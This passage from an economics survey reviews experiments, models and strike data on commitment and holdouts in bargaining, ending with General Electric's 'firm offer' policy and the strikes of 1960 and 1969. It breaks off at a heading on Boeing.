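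A bargainer can also commit by sending a delegate. In *Strategic Delegation*, Fershtman and Gneezy (2001) let players in an ultimatum game do this. A responder could write a contract that paid the delegate only for bringing back a large share, so the delegate had a reason to refuse anything less. Poulsen reports that responders got 48.8 percent of the money with a delegate and 39.2 percent without one, while the proposers' share fell from 49.2 to 39.4 percent. Together they collected about 88 percent either way, so delegation moved money from proposers to responders without wasting more of it. No responder wrote the contract that would have demanded the largest possible share.

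Again, it mattered whether the other side could see the commitment. When proposers couldn't see the responder's contract with the delegate, Fershtman and Gneezy found that delegation reduced the responder's share, because proposers expected a delegate to be more willing to accept a tough offer. Proposers also gained from using delegates, though they didn't need one to commit. Fershtman and Gneezy think the proposer's delegate acted as a kind of hostage, because a responder who rejected an offer would also deprive the delegate of pay.

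### Commitments under private information

In the experiments described so far, both sides knew how much there was to divide. In *To Commit or not to Commit?*, Hoffmann, Mihm and Weimann (2014) studied 360 people who did not know each other's costs. Two players could each contribute to a project that benefited both. A player who contributed alone always lost money, but both gained if both contributed. One player proposed that both contribute and that one pay the other a certain amount. In half of the sessions, the experimenters had already committed that player to contributing, whatever happened.

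This commitment reduced the rate of agreement from 72 to 36 percent when the experimenters fixed what would happen after a rejection. When players could still choose whether to contribute after a rejection, the rate fell from 55 to 47 percent, a difference that could be due to chance. When they could also chat beforehand, it fell from 91 to 73 percent. The other player would benefit from the committed contribution even without an agreement, so they had to be paid to add their own. Committed players offered too little. In the first setting, only 38 of their 150 offers would have left the other player better off by accepting.

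The players had not chosen to commit, and their commitment weakened their bargaining position by binding them to give something away. Committing to a tough demand is meant to strengthen that position, so these figures are not strong evidence against it. The experiment is more informative about communication, which raised agreement by 36 points without the commitment and by 26 points with it.

Voluntary commitments can also help when one side knows something the other doesn't. In *Information-Signaling in Pre-Trial Bargaining*, Guerra, Lavie and Turrini (2025) recruited 2,041 British adults for a simulated lawsuit over a defective phone. The defendant knew whether the claim was worth 150 points or 50, and made a single settlement offer. If the plaintiff refused, a trial cost each side 30 points. Some defendants could pledge that, if the case went to trial, they would pay the value of the claim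 to a research fund as well as to the plaintiff. Defendants who owed little had less to lose by pledging, so a pledge was evidence that the claim was small. These defendants pledged more often, and the pledges reduced the number of trials.

However, when a defendant could have made the pledge and didn't, plaintiffs rejected otherwise generous offers. If people treat a failure to commit as a sign of weakness, merely making commitments available pressures everyone to use them. That could encourage a race even among bargainers who would prefer that nobody committed.

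### Small stakes and an obvious fair split

The median participant in Jena earned 11 euros, so the satisfaction of rejecting an insulting demand cost little. Larger stakes might make people more willing to give in, which would reduce impasse but also make greedy commitments more rewarding. Bolton and Karagözoğlu note that Roth and colleagues got similar results with $30 as with $10, but $30 is still far less than a year's wages or the value of a disputed territory.

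The participants in Jena were students, as were most of those in Pennsylvania. Guerra and colleagues used a sample representative of the British population, but each person played against a computer program. Participants were willing to accept offers that left them no gain, which people rarely do when another person makes the offer. If resentment keeps commitments moderate, it may do so less well when the other side is a machine.

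None of the experiments had people race against a clock, either. In the Jena experiment, both players committed at a time the experimenters set, committing was free, and commitments always succeeded. The forecast that both sides will try to claim everything assumes that commitments can fail, so the experiment did not test it under the right conditions.

The most important limit of the Jena evidence is probably that an equal split was so obvious, because two strangers with randomly assigned roles were dividing a known sum. Bolton and Karagözoğlu's bargainers had two standards to choose from. Before bargaining, they privately estimated what a neutral arbitrator would consider fair. Across the three versions of the experiment, better performers put their own fair share at 65 to 67 percent on average, while their partners put the better performers' share at 56 to 59 percent. If both sides had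 bound themselves to these averages, their demands would have exceeded the budget by 7 to 10 percent, and both would have earned nothing from the bargain.

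## Laboratory bargaining in which both sides can hold out

Two bargainers whose demands clash usually have time to reconsider. Either can give in, but each would prefer the other to do it, and the surplus shrinks until one of them concedes. This is called a *war of attrition*. In experiments where people could hold out like this, demands clashed far more often than among the practiced players in Jena, but the average pair lost only about a tenth of the money.

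### Why ordinary bargainers imitate obstinate ones

The standard model comes from *Bargaining and Reputation* (Abreu and Gul, 2000). Most bargainers in the model are ordinary people who want money, dislike waiting and can concede whenever they like. A few are obstinate types with a fixed demand. Neither player knows which kind the other is. Both announce demands, and if these add up to no more than the sum being divided, they settle at once. Otherwise each player decides, moment by moment, whether to hold out or accept what the other's demand leaves.

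Suppose the pie is 30 points, obstinate players always demand 20, and ordinary players always ask for 15. A demand for 20 would then prove that a player was obstinate, and an ordinary opponent would settle for 10 because waiting would gain nothing. But then ordinary players could also get 20 by asking for it, so some of them will imitate the obstinate players. Once they do, a demand for 20 no longer proves that a player is obstinate, and the opponent has a reason to wait to see whether the player will back down.

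Levin (2006), in lecture notes also titled *Bargaining and Reputation*, works out how long they wait. Suppose both players have demanded 20 points and the pie shrinks by 1 percent per second. Conceding now is worth 10 points, and waiting another second reduces that by 0.1 points. If the opponent concedes during that second, the player gets 20 points instead of 10. The expected gain from waiting therefore equals the loss when the opponent has a 1 percent chance of conceding each second. If the chance were higher, the player would always wait, and if it were lower, the player would concede immediately. In equilibrium, each side therefore concedes at a rate of 1 percent per second. More generally, if the players demand shares *a* and *b* and the pie shrinks at rate *r*, the player who demanded *a* concedes at the rate *r*(1 − *a*)/(*a* + *b* − 1).

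Only ordinary players concede, so the longer a player holds out, the more likely they are to be obstinate. If 5 percent of players are obstinate at the start, a player who has held out for two minutes has a 17 percent chance of being obstinate. After four minutes the chance is 55 percent, and after five minutes only obstinate players are left. A permanent impasse occurs only when two obstinate players meet, which happens in 0.25 percent of these conflicts (5 percent squared).

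Delay does much more damage than impasse in this example. By the time somebody concedes, the pie has shrunk by a third on average. An ordinary player can expect about 10 points, no better than conceding at the start and 5 points less than an even split.

The loss is this large because the players made equal demands. If one of them asked for 18 points instead of 20, the formula would have the greedier player conceding at 1.25 percent per second and the more moderate one at 1.5 percent. At these rates, the moderate player would be the first to become known as certainly obstinate. An ordinary opponent would give in at that moment, so the moderate player would wait for it instead of conceding at 1.5 percent. The rates can hold only if the greedier player sometimes gives in at the very start. This happens in 39 percent of conflicts when 5 percent of players are obstinate, and in 90 percent when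 only one player in a million is.

When obstinacy is very rare, a player who is slightly more moderate than the opponent nearly always wins at once. Abreu and Gul show that delay disappears as the chance of obstinacy approaches zero. In that limit, if players can imitate obstinate types with many different demands, equally patient players split the pie evenly, and if one player is more patient, that player gets more. Sanktjohanser (2022), in *Optimally Stubborn*, found that this prediction about shares depends on obstinate players being unable to choose their demands. If they can choose their opening demands, ordinary players could end up with any feasible payoff, even when obstinacy is rare.

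### Dividing 30 points

Embrey, Fréchette and Lehrer (2015) tested the model in an experiment. Two players each demanded part of a 30-point pie. If their demands added up to more than 30 points, they repeatedly chose between insisting and giving in. The six versions differed in whether people might meet a computer player and in which demands they could choose. The computer players made a fixed demand and never conceded. Participants knew how common these players were and how they behaved, but not whether they were facing one.

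In the control version, which had no computer players, 71.4 percent of matches began with incompatible demands. Yet the average loss was only 10.5 percent of the pie. The formula for expected loss shows how the two figures fit together:

| Term | Control version |
|---|---|
| Both commit | 1 |
| Demands incompatible | 0.714 |
| Neither yields in time × share of surplus destroyed | 0.147 |
| **Expected loss** | **0.105** |

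The first term is 1 because the rules made every player take a position. These positions were weaker than true commitments because players could abandon them without a penalty, though a player who did so had to accept the other side's demand in full. The last two terms appear together because their product follows from the other figures (10.5 divided by 0.714 is 14.7). Their product is the average percentage of the pie lost across all clashes, including any that ended immediately. If a fifth of the clashes had ended before the pie began to shrink, the rest would have destroyed about 18 percent of it on average.

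When Embrey and colleagues added computer players that insisted on 20 points, more participants imitated them by demanding 20 themselves. Others opened by asking for only a third of the pie, which is what such a player leaves. Embrey and colleagues interpret these low demands as a wish to avoid conflict.

The model predicted less well how long people would fight. Delays averaged roughly three to seven times the theoretical upper bound, and participants made aggressive demands too often. *Reputational Spillovers* (2026), a theoretical paper on bargaining with several opponents at once, suggests that the laboratory had more obstinacy than the experimenters had programmed. Some participants may have been stubborn themselves, or have expected others to be. That would lengthen conflicts between unequal demands, because the greedier player gives in at the start less often when obstinacy is more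 common. Pride or overconfidence could also have kept people fighting.

### Adding a way out

Outside the laboratory, a bargainer can often leave and take an *outside option*, which is whatever they can get without a deal. Heggedal, Helland and Knutsen (2022), in *The Power of Outside Options in the Presence of Obstinate Types*, studied whether even a fairly poor option would discourage people from pretending to be obstinate. Students in Norway and Denmark took turns proposing how to divide a pie that shrank by 10 percent after each round without a deal. In some versions, each student had a one-in-four chance of facing a robot that insisted on 70 percent of the pie. In some versions, either player could end the talks on their turn, which gave each of them a third of the current pie.

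The option was worth only slightly more than the 30 percent that the robots offered, but in theory that is enough to make imitating them pointless. An ordinary player who faces a demand for 70 percent does better by leaving, so someone who imitates a robot ends up with a third of the pie. They could instead have asked for about 53 percent and expected an ordinary opponent to accept. Compte and Jehiel derived this prediction in 2002.

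The table leaves out the first three games, which served as practice, and the robots' own demands. The figures for delays and losses cover only pairs of humans.

| | Opening demands above two thirds | Average delay in rounds | Share of pie lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robots, no outside option | 46% | 1.6 | 13% |
| Robots, outside option | 13% | 0.3 | 11% |
| No robots, no outside option | 11% | 0.9 | 7% |
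| No robots, outside option | 10% | 0.3 | 9% |

When robots were present, the outside option reduced both imitation and delay by more than two thirds, but the loss fell only from 13 to 11 percent. Without robots, the loss was slightly higher with the option than without it. Both differences in loss could be due to chance.

People left too often for efficiency to improve. With robots in the game, 18 percent of matches between humans ended with the responder leaving at the first opportunity. Leaving immediately destroys a third of the pie, about as much as four rounds of delay. Matches that ended in agreement lost only 2 percent of the pie, so departures accounted for more than 80 percent of the total loss.

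Many of the students who left had been offered more than the outside option was worth. In the version without robots, responders who left at once had faced an average demand of 61 percent, so accepting would have given them an average of 39 percent of the pie instead of 33. Heggedal and colleagues attribute this mainly to a dislike of getting less than the other player. Accepting 39 percent puts the responder 22 points behind, whereas leaving gives both players the same amount. A responder would rather give up the extra 6 points and leave if each point of disadvantage feels as bad as losing slightly more than a quarter of a point. Some may also have wanted to punish a greedy proposer.

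This resentment probably helped keep commitments moderate in Jena, but here it led players to waste money. One difference is that the Jena players could see a greedy commitment fail and had nothing to gain by making another. In Heggedal and colleagues' experiment, greedy demands declined in the early games but then leveled off, although responders kept refusing them.

Other experiments also give little evidence that outside options save money. Chang, Kim and Lim (2022) gave buyers an outside option and found that it did not significantly change what buyers or sellers earned. Some buyers turned down the current offer because they were too optimistic about the next one. In *Reference points in sequential bargaining*, Brekke, Ciccone and colleagues found that an outside option changed how people divided the pie only if it was worth more than they would otherwise have received. Heggedal and colleagues'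 option was too small to do this, and responders immediately accepted demands averaging 53 percent, as the theory without obstinate players predicts. A modest outside option seems to shorten bargaining without changing how people divide the pie, but people who leave may lose what this saves.

### How much obstinacy there is

The robots made people more aggressive toward each other. Without an outside option, the loss between two humans rose from 7 percent to 13 percent when either player might have been a robot. When Heggedal and colleagues told players after each game whether they had faced a robot, 45 percent still opened by demanding 70 percent of the pie, the same share as when players weren't told. This suggests that people weren't greedier just because a robot could take the blame.

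Heggedal and colleagues think the robots mattered because they gave everyone the same idea of what an obstinate bargainer demands. To test this, they allowed only two demands, 50 and 70 percent of the pie, so there was just one way to be obstinate. Without robots, 24 percent of opening demands were then for 70 percent, compared with 51 percent with robots. Limiting the choices therefore encouraged obstinate demands much less than showing people an example did, although the experimenters did not ask participants what they believed.

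Some people were demanding even when they had nobody to imitate. Heggedal and colleagues estimate that 10 to 13 percent of their participants were obstinate, based on how many asked for more than two thirds in the three versions where imitation was rare. If 12 percent of people never gave in, two of them would meet in about 1.4 percent of bargains. The true figure is probably lower, because in games without robots or an outside option, only half of the first proposers who opened by asking for more than two thirds did so again when they made a second proposal.

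Online sales provide a rough check. Send and Serena (2022), in *An Empirical Analysis of Insistent Bargaining*, examined 6.7 million eBay negotiations in which a buyer made an offer and the seller replied with a price. In 1.3 percent, the seller repeated the original asking price. This figure understates how often sellers insisted, because it leaves out those who declined an offer without naming a price. The best predictor of whether a seller would insist was whether they had done so before, which fits the idea that obstinacy is a lasting trait.

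Insisting did not seem to help sellers. Only 9.6 percent of negotiations in which the seller insisted led to a sale, compared with 32.3 percent of the others, and the sellers who insisted and made a sale did not get a significantly better price. Less experienced sellers insisted more than twice as often as experienced ones. But a failed negotiation is not necessarily a loss to the seller, who may find another buyer. Sellers were also more likely to insist when they were bargaining with several buyers at once.

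### When nobody can concede

It may seem odd that players who could back down lost about a tenth of the pie, while Chlaß and Miettinen's players, who could not, eventually lost almost nothing. One reason is that overclaiming is cheaper when retreat is possible. Suppose a player can be sure of 15 points out of 30 by asking for 15, and considers asking for 20:

- If demands are irrevocable, asking for 20 earns nothing unless the opponent has left that much. It is worthwhile only if the chance of this is above three quarters.
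- If players can concede, this player can hold out until the pie has shrunk by a tenth and then accept half of what remains, or 13.5 points. If the opponent gives in first, the player gets at least 18 points. Asking for 20 is then worthwhile even if the opponent gives in only slightly more than a third of the time.

People who can retreat therefore have reason to start more fights, but they lose less in each one. They may also have reason to prolong a fight, since every refusal makes them look more obstinate. In Jena, players could see at once that a commitment was final, so they had nothing to learn by waiting. They also had an obvious even split to aim for and no robots to suggest a different demand.

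The comparison does not prove that irrevocable commitments are safer, because the experiments had different rules and participants. It also depends on how much practice the pairs had, since inexperienced pairs in Jena lost roughly three times the share that pairs in the 30-point control version lost.

Losses stayed low in the 30-point game because players could concede. If players in the control version had made the same demands but been unable to concede, they would have lost the whole pie in 71.4 percent of matches, and the average loss would have been almost seven times as large. People who knew that their demands were final would probably ask for less, as players in Jena learned to do. It would be worse if bargainers made bold demands because they expected to be able to retreat, and then found that they could not.

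Suppose that each player in the control version had some chance of getting stuck after making a demand, independently of the other. Even if every other clash ended immediately, the pairs in which both were stuck would lose everything:

| Chance that a player is stuck | Share of pie lost to permanent impasse |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.7% |
| 50% | 18% |
| 90% | 58% |
| 100% | 71% |

If each player independently had a 10 percent chance of getting stuck, permanent impasse would waste 0.7 percent of the pie. That is much less than delay wasted in the actual experiment, because one player who can still concede is enough to prevent impasse. By 50 percent, impasse would waste more than delay did. If players got stuck only through events that trapped both at once, such as a public quarrel, a 10 percent chance of such an event would waste 7 percent of the pie.

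## Strikes and holdouts in contract negotiations

Unions and firms bargain much as players did in the experiments where both sides could hold out, but with months of pay at stake. In the United States in the 1970s and 1980s, about one in ten negotiations over large union contracts led to a strike. Nearly half ran past the deadline while the employees kept working.

### What happened when contracts expired

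Cramton and Tracy (1992), in *Strikes and Holdouts in Wage Bargaining*, studied 5,002 negotiations from 1970 to 1989, each covering at least 1,000 workers. They counted a negotiation as a *holdout* if there was no strike and the two sides signed a new contract more than a day after the old one expired. During a holdout, employees work under the expired contract while talks continue.

| Outcome | Share of negotiations | Median length | Mean length |
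|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement by the day after expiration | about 43% | | |
| Holdout | 47% | 32 days | 63 days |
| Strike | 10% | 27 days | 43 days |
| Lockout by the firm | 0.4% | | |

The strike lengths leave out any holdout that came first. Counting it, disputes that led to a strike lasted 76 days on average.

Most of the pairs that settled in time did so at the last moment. About 12 percent of negotiations ended before the old contract expired, and another 31 percent ended on the expiration date or the day after. Neither side loses much by waiting until then, so neither has much reason to concede earlier.

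A holdout is cheaper than a strike because production continues and workers still receive their old wage, but it does have costs. Employees may "work to rule", doing exactly what the expired contract requires and no more. During one dispute, pilots at American Airlines lowered their landing gear early to waste fuel. Outdated work rules also stay in force, and customers who fear a strike may go elsewhere.

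Nobody has measured these costs precisely. In *The Determinants of U.S. Labor Disputes* (1994), Cramton and Tracy fitted a model to the data by assuming that productivity falls by 25 percent in a strike and 4 percent in a holdout. On those assumptions, a day of holdout costs about a sixth as much as a day of strike. But holdouts were so common, and some lasted so long, that every 100 negotiations would have lost the equivalent of about 470 strike days to holdouts, compared with about 430 to strikes.

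The chance of a costly clash was therefore 57 percent if holdouts count as clashes and about 10 percent if they don't. Whether clashes became more or less common also depends on this choice. Between the 1970s and the 1980s, the share of negotiations with a strike fell from 13 to 9 percent, while the share with a holdout rose from 39 to 53 percent.

### Strikes in 2025

*Major Work Stoppages in 2025* (Bureau of Labor Statistics, 2026) reports that 30 strikes and lockouts of at least 1,000 workers began in 2025, involving 306,800 workers in total. The average for 2006 to 2025 was 17.8 such stoppages a year, and the record was 470, in 1952.

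The 2025 stoppages led to about 1.5 million lost days of work. If roughly 160 million employees each worked 250 days that year, this was 0.004 percent of all working time, or one day in 27,000. The share was 0.43 percent in 1959 and 0.06 percent in 2000, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' historical tables (*Work Stoppages Involving 1,000 or More Workers, 1947-2003* for 1959, and the edition running to 2008 for 2000). The number of workers involved is a poor guide to the time lost. Stoppages in 2024 involved fewer workers than those in 2025 but led to more than twice as many lost days (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Major Work Stoppages in 2024*, 2025).

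Most work stoppages are too small for the official count. The Economic Policy Institute reports in *A growing number of workers went on strike in 2025* (2026) that Cornell University's Labor Action Tracker found 303 stoppages that year, including 298 strikes and 5 lockouts. Many were set to end on a fixed date rather than continue until one side gave in. Johnnie Kallas, who launched the tracker, told Becker's Hospital Review that most healthcare strikes have a fixed length (*In a cooling strike climate, healthcare heated up*, 2026). Healthcare and social assistance lost more days to strikes in 2025 than any other industry.

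None of these figures shows what share of negotiations end in a strike. Thirty stoppages would mean a strike in 10 percent of negotiations if 300 large contracts had come up for renewal, but in only 3 percent if 1,000 had. The denominator for the share of working time lost includes millions of employees with no union contract to negotiate.

Bargaining notices could provide a better denominator. *The Use of Replacement Workers in Union Contract Negotiations* (Cramton and Tracy, 1998) explains that private-sector bargainers covered by the National Labor Relations Act must notify the Federal Mediation and Conciliation Service before a strike. But the act does not cover state and local governments, where 17 of the 30 major stoppages in 2025 took place. In addition, workers in 70 of the tracker's stoppages were seeking a first contract, so they had no old one to work under during negotiations.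 Cramton and Tracy's records of individual negotiations are therefore still a better guide to how often bargaining fails, although they are more than thirty years old.

### Strikes as a test of what the firm can pay

Many economists think that strikes happen not because of commitments but because the firm knows how much it can afford and the union doesn't.

Suppose a contract will last 1,000 days. Each worker's labor is worth either $400 or $390 a day to the firm, and only the firm knows which. During a strike the firm earns nothing, and workers can make $200 a day elsewhere. If the union knew the truth, the two sides would split the gain evenly, at a daily wage of $300 if the labor is worth $400 and $295 if it is worth $390. So any firm would like the union to believe the labor is worth $390.

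The union can demand $300 and agree to $295 only after a strike of 48 days:

- A firm that values the work at $400 earns $100,000 per worker by paying $300 at once. Enduring the strike to get the lower wage would leave it with $99,960, so it pays.
- A firm that values the work at $390 earns $90,000 by paying $300 at once and $90,440 by enduring the strike, so it endures.

The strike proves that the second firm really couldn't pay as much. But it costs the two sides $9,120 per worker, nearly twice the $5,000 they were arguing about.

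Some negotiators seem to think this way. On the fifth day of a 1984 strike at General Motors in Canada, a union leader said he might believe the company had nothing more to offer "after a month, but not after five days".

Cramton and Tracy's model works similarly but allows for many levels of profitability. It also explains why holdouts last about as long as strikes. A firm loses less from each day of a holdout than from each day of a strike, but it also has less to gain by waiting, because the union has a weaker threat and so gets a smaller raise. Under the model's main assumptions, these two effects cancel out.

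Private information gives the union a reason to test the firm with a strike, but it does not by itself explain why the strike lasts for weeks. If the union could lower its demand as soon as the firm refused, the firm could refuse and get the lower wage a moment later. Cramton and Tracy (2003) acknowledge in *Unions, Bargaining and Strikes* that their model prevents this by assuming that the union cannot improve its offer while it waits for a reply. Other models, which John Kennan and Robert Wilson have analyzed in detail, let bargainers revise their offers at intervals. In standard versions, disputes vanish as these intervals shrink to nothing. So even this rival explanation requires a limited form of commitment, which is an inability to revise offers quickly.

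### What wages and strike lengths can tell us

An older theory comes closer to Schelling's description of union officials who stake their reputations on a wage. In 1969, Orley Ashenfelter and George Johnson argued that union leaders may prefer a strike to bringing a poor offer to members who expect a good one, because the members might accuse them of selling out. As the strike continues, members expect less, until the leaders can safely sign a deal.

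The main explanations make different predictions, but they overlap:

| Why the strike happens | Wage after a longer strike | When strikes should be common |
|---|---|---|
| The firm has private information about its profits | Lower | The union is unsure what the firm can pay |
| Union leaders can't yet sell a deal to their members | Lower | Members expect more than the firm will pay |
| Both sides made commitments and can't back down cheaply | Could be higher or lower | Neither side knew how costly backing down would be |
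| Each side waits for the other to concede (war of attrition) | Whatever the winner demanded | Either side may be an obstinate type |

Cramton and Tracy doubt that the war of attrition describes most wage talks, because a wage is easy to compromise on.

Economists have tested the private-information explanation by checking whether longer strikes end in lower wages. Sheena McConnell found that wages in the United States fell by 3 percent for every 100 days of strike. In *Strikes and Wages* (1988), David Card found no systematic relation in a large sample of Canadian contracts. Later studies of Spanish and Canadian contracts also found no clear relation at first, but found that wages declined with strike length once they allowed for the fact that wages and strikes might influence each other.

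Even if McConnell is right that wages fall as a strike goes on, the effect would be hard to detect, because a 43-day strike would lower the wage by only 1.3 percent. Finding a decline would not establish the private-information explanation, because Ashenfelter and Johnson's theory also predicts one. The explanation could also hold without a decline, since wages could rise during a strike if the union had the private information or if its position improved as the strike went on.

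A more direct test is whether disputes are more common when the union has more reason to be uncertain. Cramton and Tracy (1994) measured uncertainty by how much a firm's stock price moved independently of the market. From 1970 to 1981, a one-standard-deviation increase in this measure was associated with a 4-percentage-point rise in the share of negotiations that ended in a strike or holdout. The association disappeared from 1982 to 1989. A study of Japan found that uncertainty about the whole economy was associated with more disputes, but uncertainty about a particular industry was associated with fewer.

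The evidence from the 1970s supports the private-information explanation, but it doesn't rule out commitments as a cause. When a firm's prospects are hard to predict, both sides may also be unsure how much they would lose by backing down, and in Crawford's model that uncertainty leads to impasse.

The evidence from wage controls is similarly ambiguous. McConnell estimated that the first stage of President Nixon's controls reduced the share of negotiations with a strike by nearly 5 percentage points, compared with an average of 13.8 percent. In Cramton and Tracy's explanation, a legal limit on raises forces unions to ask for less, so more firms accept at once. But in Ellingsen and Miettinen's model of commitment, a limit on demands can also prevent clashes.

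To isolate the effect of commitments, researchers would need to know what each side had pledged before the deadline, who had heard the pledge and what that side would have lost by breaking it. Strike statistics record dates, numbers of workers and wages. Researchers can use them to set an upper limit on how often commitment races cause strikes, but not to work out the actual frequency.

### The threat of replacement

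A firm that can hire replacement workers during a strike has an outside option, so its union has less to gain by striking. In a 1995 working paper, Cramton and Tracy estimated that a ban on replacement workers would have raised the share of negotiations with a strike by 3 percentage points in 1982–1989, an increase of 30 percent.

The version published in 1998 cut this estimate roughly in half. It put the increase at 1.4 points for the 1980s as a whole and 1.7 points for the years after August 1981, when President Reagan fired striking air traffic controllers. Neither estimate was precise enough to rule out zero effect.

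The effect was small partly because unions facing a high risk of replacement held out instead of striking. Cramton and Tracy estimated that a ban on replacement workers would have made strikes a larger share of disputes but reduced the share of negotiations with any dispute by 16 percentage points. The threat of replacement seems to have made disputes less destructive but more frequent. Similarly, in the experiment by Heggedal and colleagues, an outside option discouraged greedy demands without clearly reducing the total loss.

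Canadian estimates are larger but inconsistent. Cramton, Morley Gunderson and Tracy compared provinces and years with and without bans. Under a ban, strikes lasted 24 days longer and the share of negotiations with a strike was 12 percentage points higher, though the latter estimate was imprecise. John Budd studied manufacturing contracts and found no significant effect from Quebec's ban. Besides banning replacement workers, the Canadian laws restricted firms from using managers or transferred staff to keep production going.

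### What a strike costs each side

In Cramton and Tracy's American data, the average contract lasted 2.7 years and the average strike lasted 43 days, or 4.4 percent of that time. If the alternative to a deal is a strike for the whole contract period, the average strike destroyed about 4.4 percent of the surplus. One negotiation in ten led to a strike, so the expected loss from strikes was about 0.4 percent. Including holdouts, at a sixth of the daily cost of a strike, raises the expected loss to about 0.9 percent.

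These losses are much smaller than the 10.5 percent in the 30-point bargaining game without computer players. One reason is that a labor contract lasts for years, so even a six-week strike leaves most of the gains intact. The estimate depends on the assumed cost of a holdout and omits lasting damage such as lost customers.

A strike can still be expensive for the people involved. A worker with no other income would need a wage about 4.6 percent above the firm's original offer to make up for 43 unpaid days by the end of the contract. In the Canadian data, the average strike lasted 59 days and cost C$7.5 million in lost wages at 1993 prices, or roughly C$4,900 per worker in a bargaining unit of average size. Cramton, Gunderson and Tracy used lost wages as a conservative estimate of the two sides' combined loss, and assumed that the firm and the union each bore half.

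The averages also include a few strikes in which workers lost their jobs. Cramton and Tracy examined 312 major strikes in the 1980s and found that firms hired permanent replacements in 6.7 percent of them, or about one in every 150 negotiations, including those without a strike. These replacements took an average of 36 percent of the jobs in the bargaining unit. Strikes with permanent replacements lasted 217 days on average, compared with 32 days when firms hired no replacements, and in many of the longest ones the two sides had effectively stopped negotiating.

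The air traffic controllers lost even more. Their strike was illegal, and after Reagan fired them, their union lost its right to represent controllers. The federal government kept its ban on rehiring the strikers until 1993.

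## "Final" offers at General Electric and Boeing

Strike statistics don't record what each side had committed to, but some employers announce their commitments. General Electric (GE) and Boeing both told their workers publicly that an offer was final, and both later paid more. These two cases can't show how often final offers fail, because they are well known for the long strikes that followed. But their records show what each side said before the strike and how its position later changed.

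### One offer for everyone

GE adopted its policy in response to a nine-week strike in 1946, in which the United Electrical Workers (UE) won a raise of 18.5 cents an hour. GE later called the settlement a "debacle". Lemuel Boulware, the vice president who took charge of labor relations the next year, wanted to end haggling. When a company starts with a low offer and then raises it, its workers credit the union with winning what the company had always meant to pay.

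*National Labor Relations Board v. General Electric Company* (1969), a ruling by the Second Circuit appeals court, describes how the policy worked. Local managers reported what workers wanted, and GE researched the cost and put together a single offer. It then advertised the offer to employees as "fair" and "firm" in plant newspapers, in letters and on television. GE would change the offer if the union pointed out facts the company had overlooked, but not because the union objected or threatened to strike.

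Backing down would have hurt GE in two ways. If GE paid more under pressure, its employees would conclude that it had held something back in its first offer. GE also gave nearly the same terms to every union and to nonunion employees. Its largest union in 1960, the International Union of Electrical Workers (IUE), represented about 70,000 of its 250,000 employees. Extending a concession to everyone would have cost GE more than three times as much as giving it to those 70,000 alone.

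Divisions among the unions also helped the policy. In 1946, according to UE, more than 90 percent of GE's organized workers belonged to one union. The IUE was set up as its rival during the anti-communist campaigns of the late 1940s, and by 1960 GE was also dealing with about a hundred smaller unions.

Before the unions began bargaining jointly, GE and the IUE renewed their contract six times, in 1951, 1952, 1954, 1955, 1960 and 1963. Only the 1960 renewal involved a national strike. The IUE also had a chance to reopen talks about job security in 1958, but it won nothing and could not get enough support for a strike.

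### The 1960 strike

GE showed the IUE its offer on August 29, 1960. The union's negotiators asked for time to suggest changes before GE publicized it, but GE went ahead the next day. In late September, before the old contract expired, GE gave the proposed 3 percent raise to its nonunion employees.

On September 28, a union negotiator proposed moving some of the money already in the offer into extra unemployment benefits, which he said would add nothing to GE's costs. Philip Moore, GE's chief negotiator, replied that after telling employees the offer was final, "we would look ridiculous to change it at this late date". Looking ridiculous was a revocation cost, and it was apparently large enough to block a change that would have cost GE no money.

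The IUE struck on October 2. Its negotiators had described all their demands as "musts", but many members were less determined. Time magazine reported that more and more of them were going back to work after two weeks. The union gave in on October 22 and signed a short memorandum before it had seen the full contract. The strike lasted 22 days, or about 2 percent of the three years until the next contract.

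Besides commitment, GE's secrecy was a cause. GE had studied what its proposals would cost but refused to share most of the figures, so the union bargained without knowing what GE could afford.

### Could GE still change its mind?

The IUE complained to the National Labor Relations Board, which ruled in December 1964 that GE had bargained in bad faith. The Second Circuit upheld that finding in October 1969, nine years after the strike. Judge Irving Kaufman wrote that an employer may open with its best offer and refuse to make concessions, but may not combine take-it-or-leave-it bargaining with so much publicity about its firmness that it can no longer change its position. He wrote that GE was "trapped by its own creation". The ruling prohibited a tactic much like the one Schelling had described.

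Judge Henry Friendly dissented from this part of the ruling and denied that GE had trapped itself. GE had let the union choose new wage talks in 1962 instead of an automatic 4 percent raise. It had also dropped an insurance exclusion that, according to the union's chief negotiator, had caused more dissatisfaction than anything else. Friendly added that a union is just as unable to retreat when it wins a good contract from one employer and announces that it will accept no less from the others.

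Evidence supported both judges. GE could still change details when it could present the change as a correction. It found this much harder just before a strike, when any change would have looked like surrender.

### The unions combine

In 1966, the IUE and seven other unions formed a joint bargaining committee. GE began formal talks with the committee only after a federal judge ruled that the company should. President Johnson also pressed for a settlement. Sixty hours before 125,000 workers were due to strike, GE raised its offer by what Time called "a tiny amount". Union leaders accepted because they feared an injunction that would have blocked the strike for 80 days. GE's magazine for office staff, *The Monogram* (1966), described the terms as "substantially" those the company had proposed.

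A local dispute in Schenectady, New York, led to an 11-week strike that year. Wise (2024), in *The Old GE, 1886-1986*, reports that the strike ended on GE's terms after a vote of 4,475 to 4,355.

UE joined the other unions for the 1969 talks, and negotiators from several unions sat at one another's bargaining tables. Three weeks before the contract expired, GE offered a raise of 20 cents an hour in the first year and only new wage talks in the second and third. It again refused to change its offer. In late October, a dozen unions representing 147,000 workers went on strike. Around Christmas, GE tried to start a return to work like the one in 1960, but failed. Serious negotiations began in January, and the strike ended in February after 102 days.

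The new contract raised pay by 50 cents an hour in total and restored the cost-of-living adjustments that GE had taken away in 1960. Time put the increase in wages and benefits at more than 25 percent. Strikers had gone more than 14 weeks without pay. GE reported that its first-quarter sales in 1970 were $441 million (22 percent) lower than a year earlier and attributed the drop to the strike. Around 1976, it wrote that the strike had "ruined our earnings for two years".

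In the simplest models, a bargainer who sees that the other side has already committed gives in. The unions had seen GE's commitment for nearly twenty years, but each time they gave in, they gave GE a reason to do the same in the next round. By 1969 they were striking to end the policy as well as to raise pay, and Time described the strike as "as much ideological as economic". In effect, the unions had responded with a standing commitment of their own, and their alliance made it harder to abandon because a union that settled alone would have been deserting the others.

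Even so, the policy wasted relatively little. The national strikes of 1960 and 1969–70 lasted 124 days in total, or about 1.5 percent of the time between the 1951 and 1973 contracts. That figure leaves out local strikes, but it also treats the 1960 strike as if every worker had joined. The policy may have had more effect on how GE and its workers divided the gains. UE says GE workers fell further and further behind those in other major industries during these years.

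### Boeing's "best and final" offer

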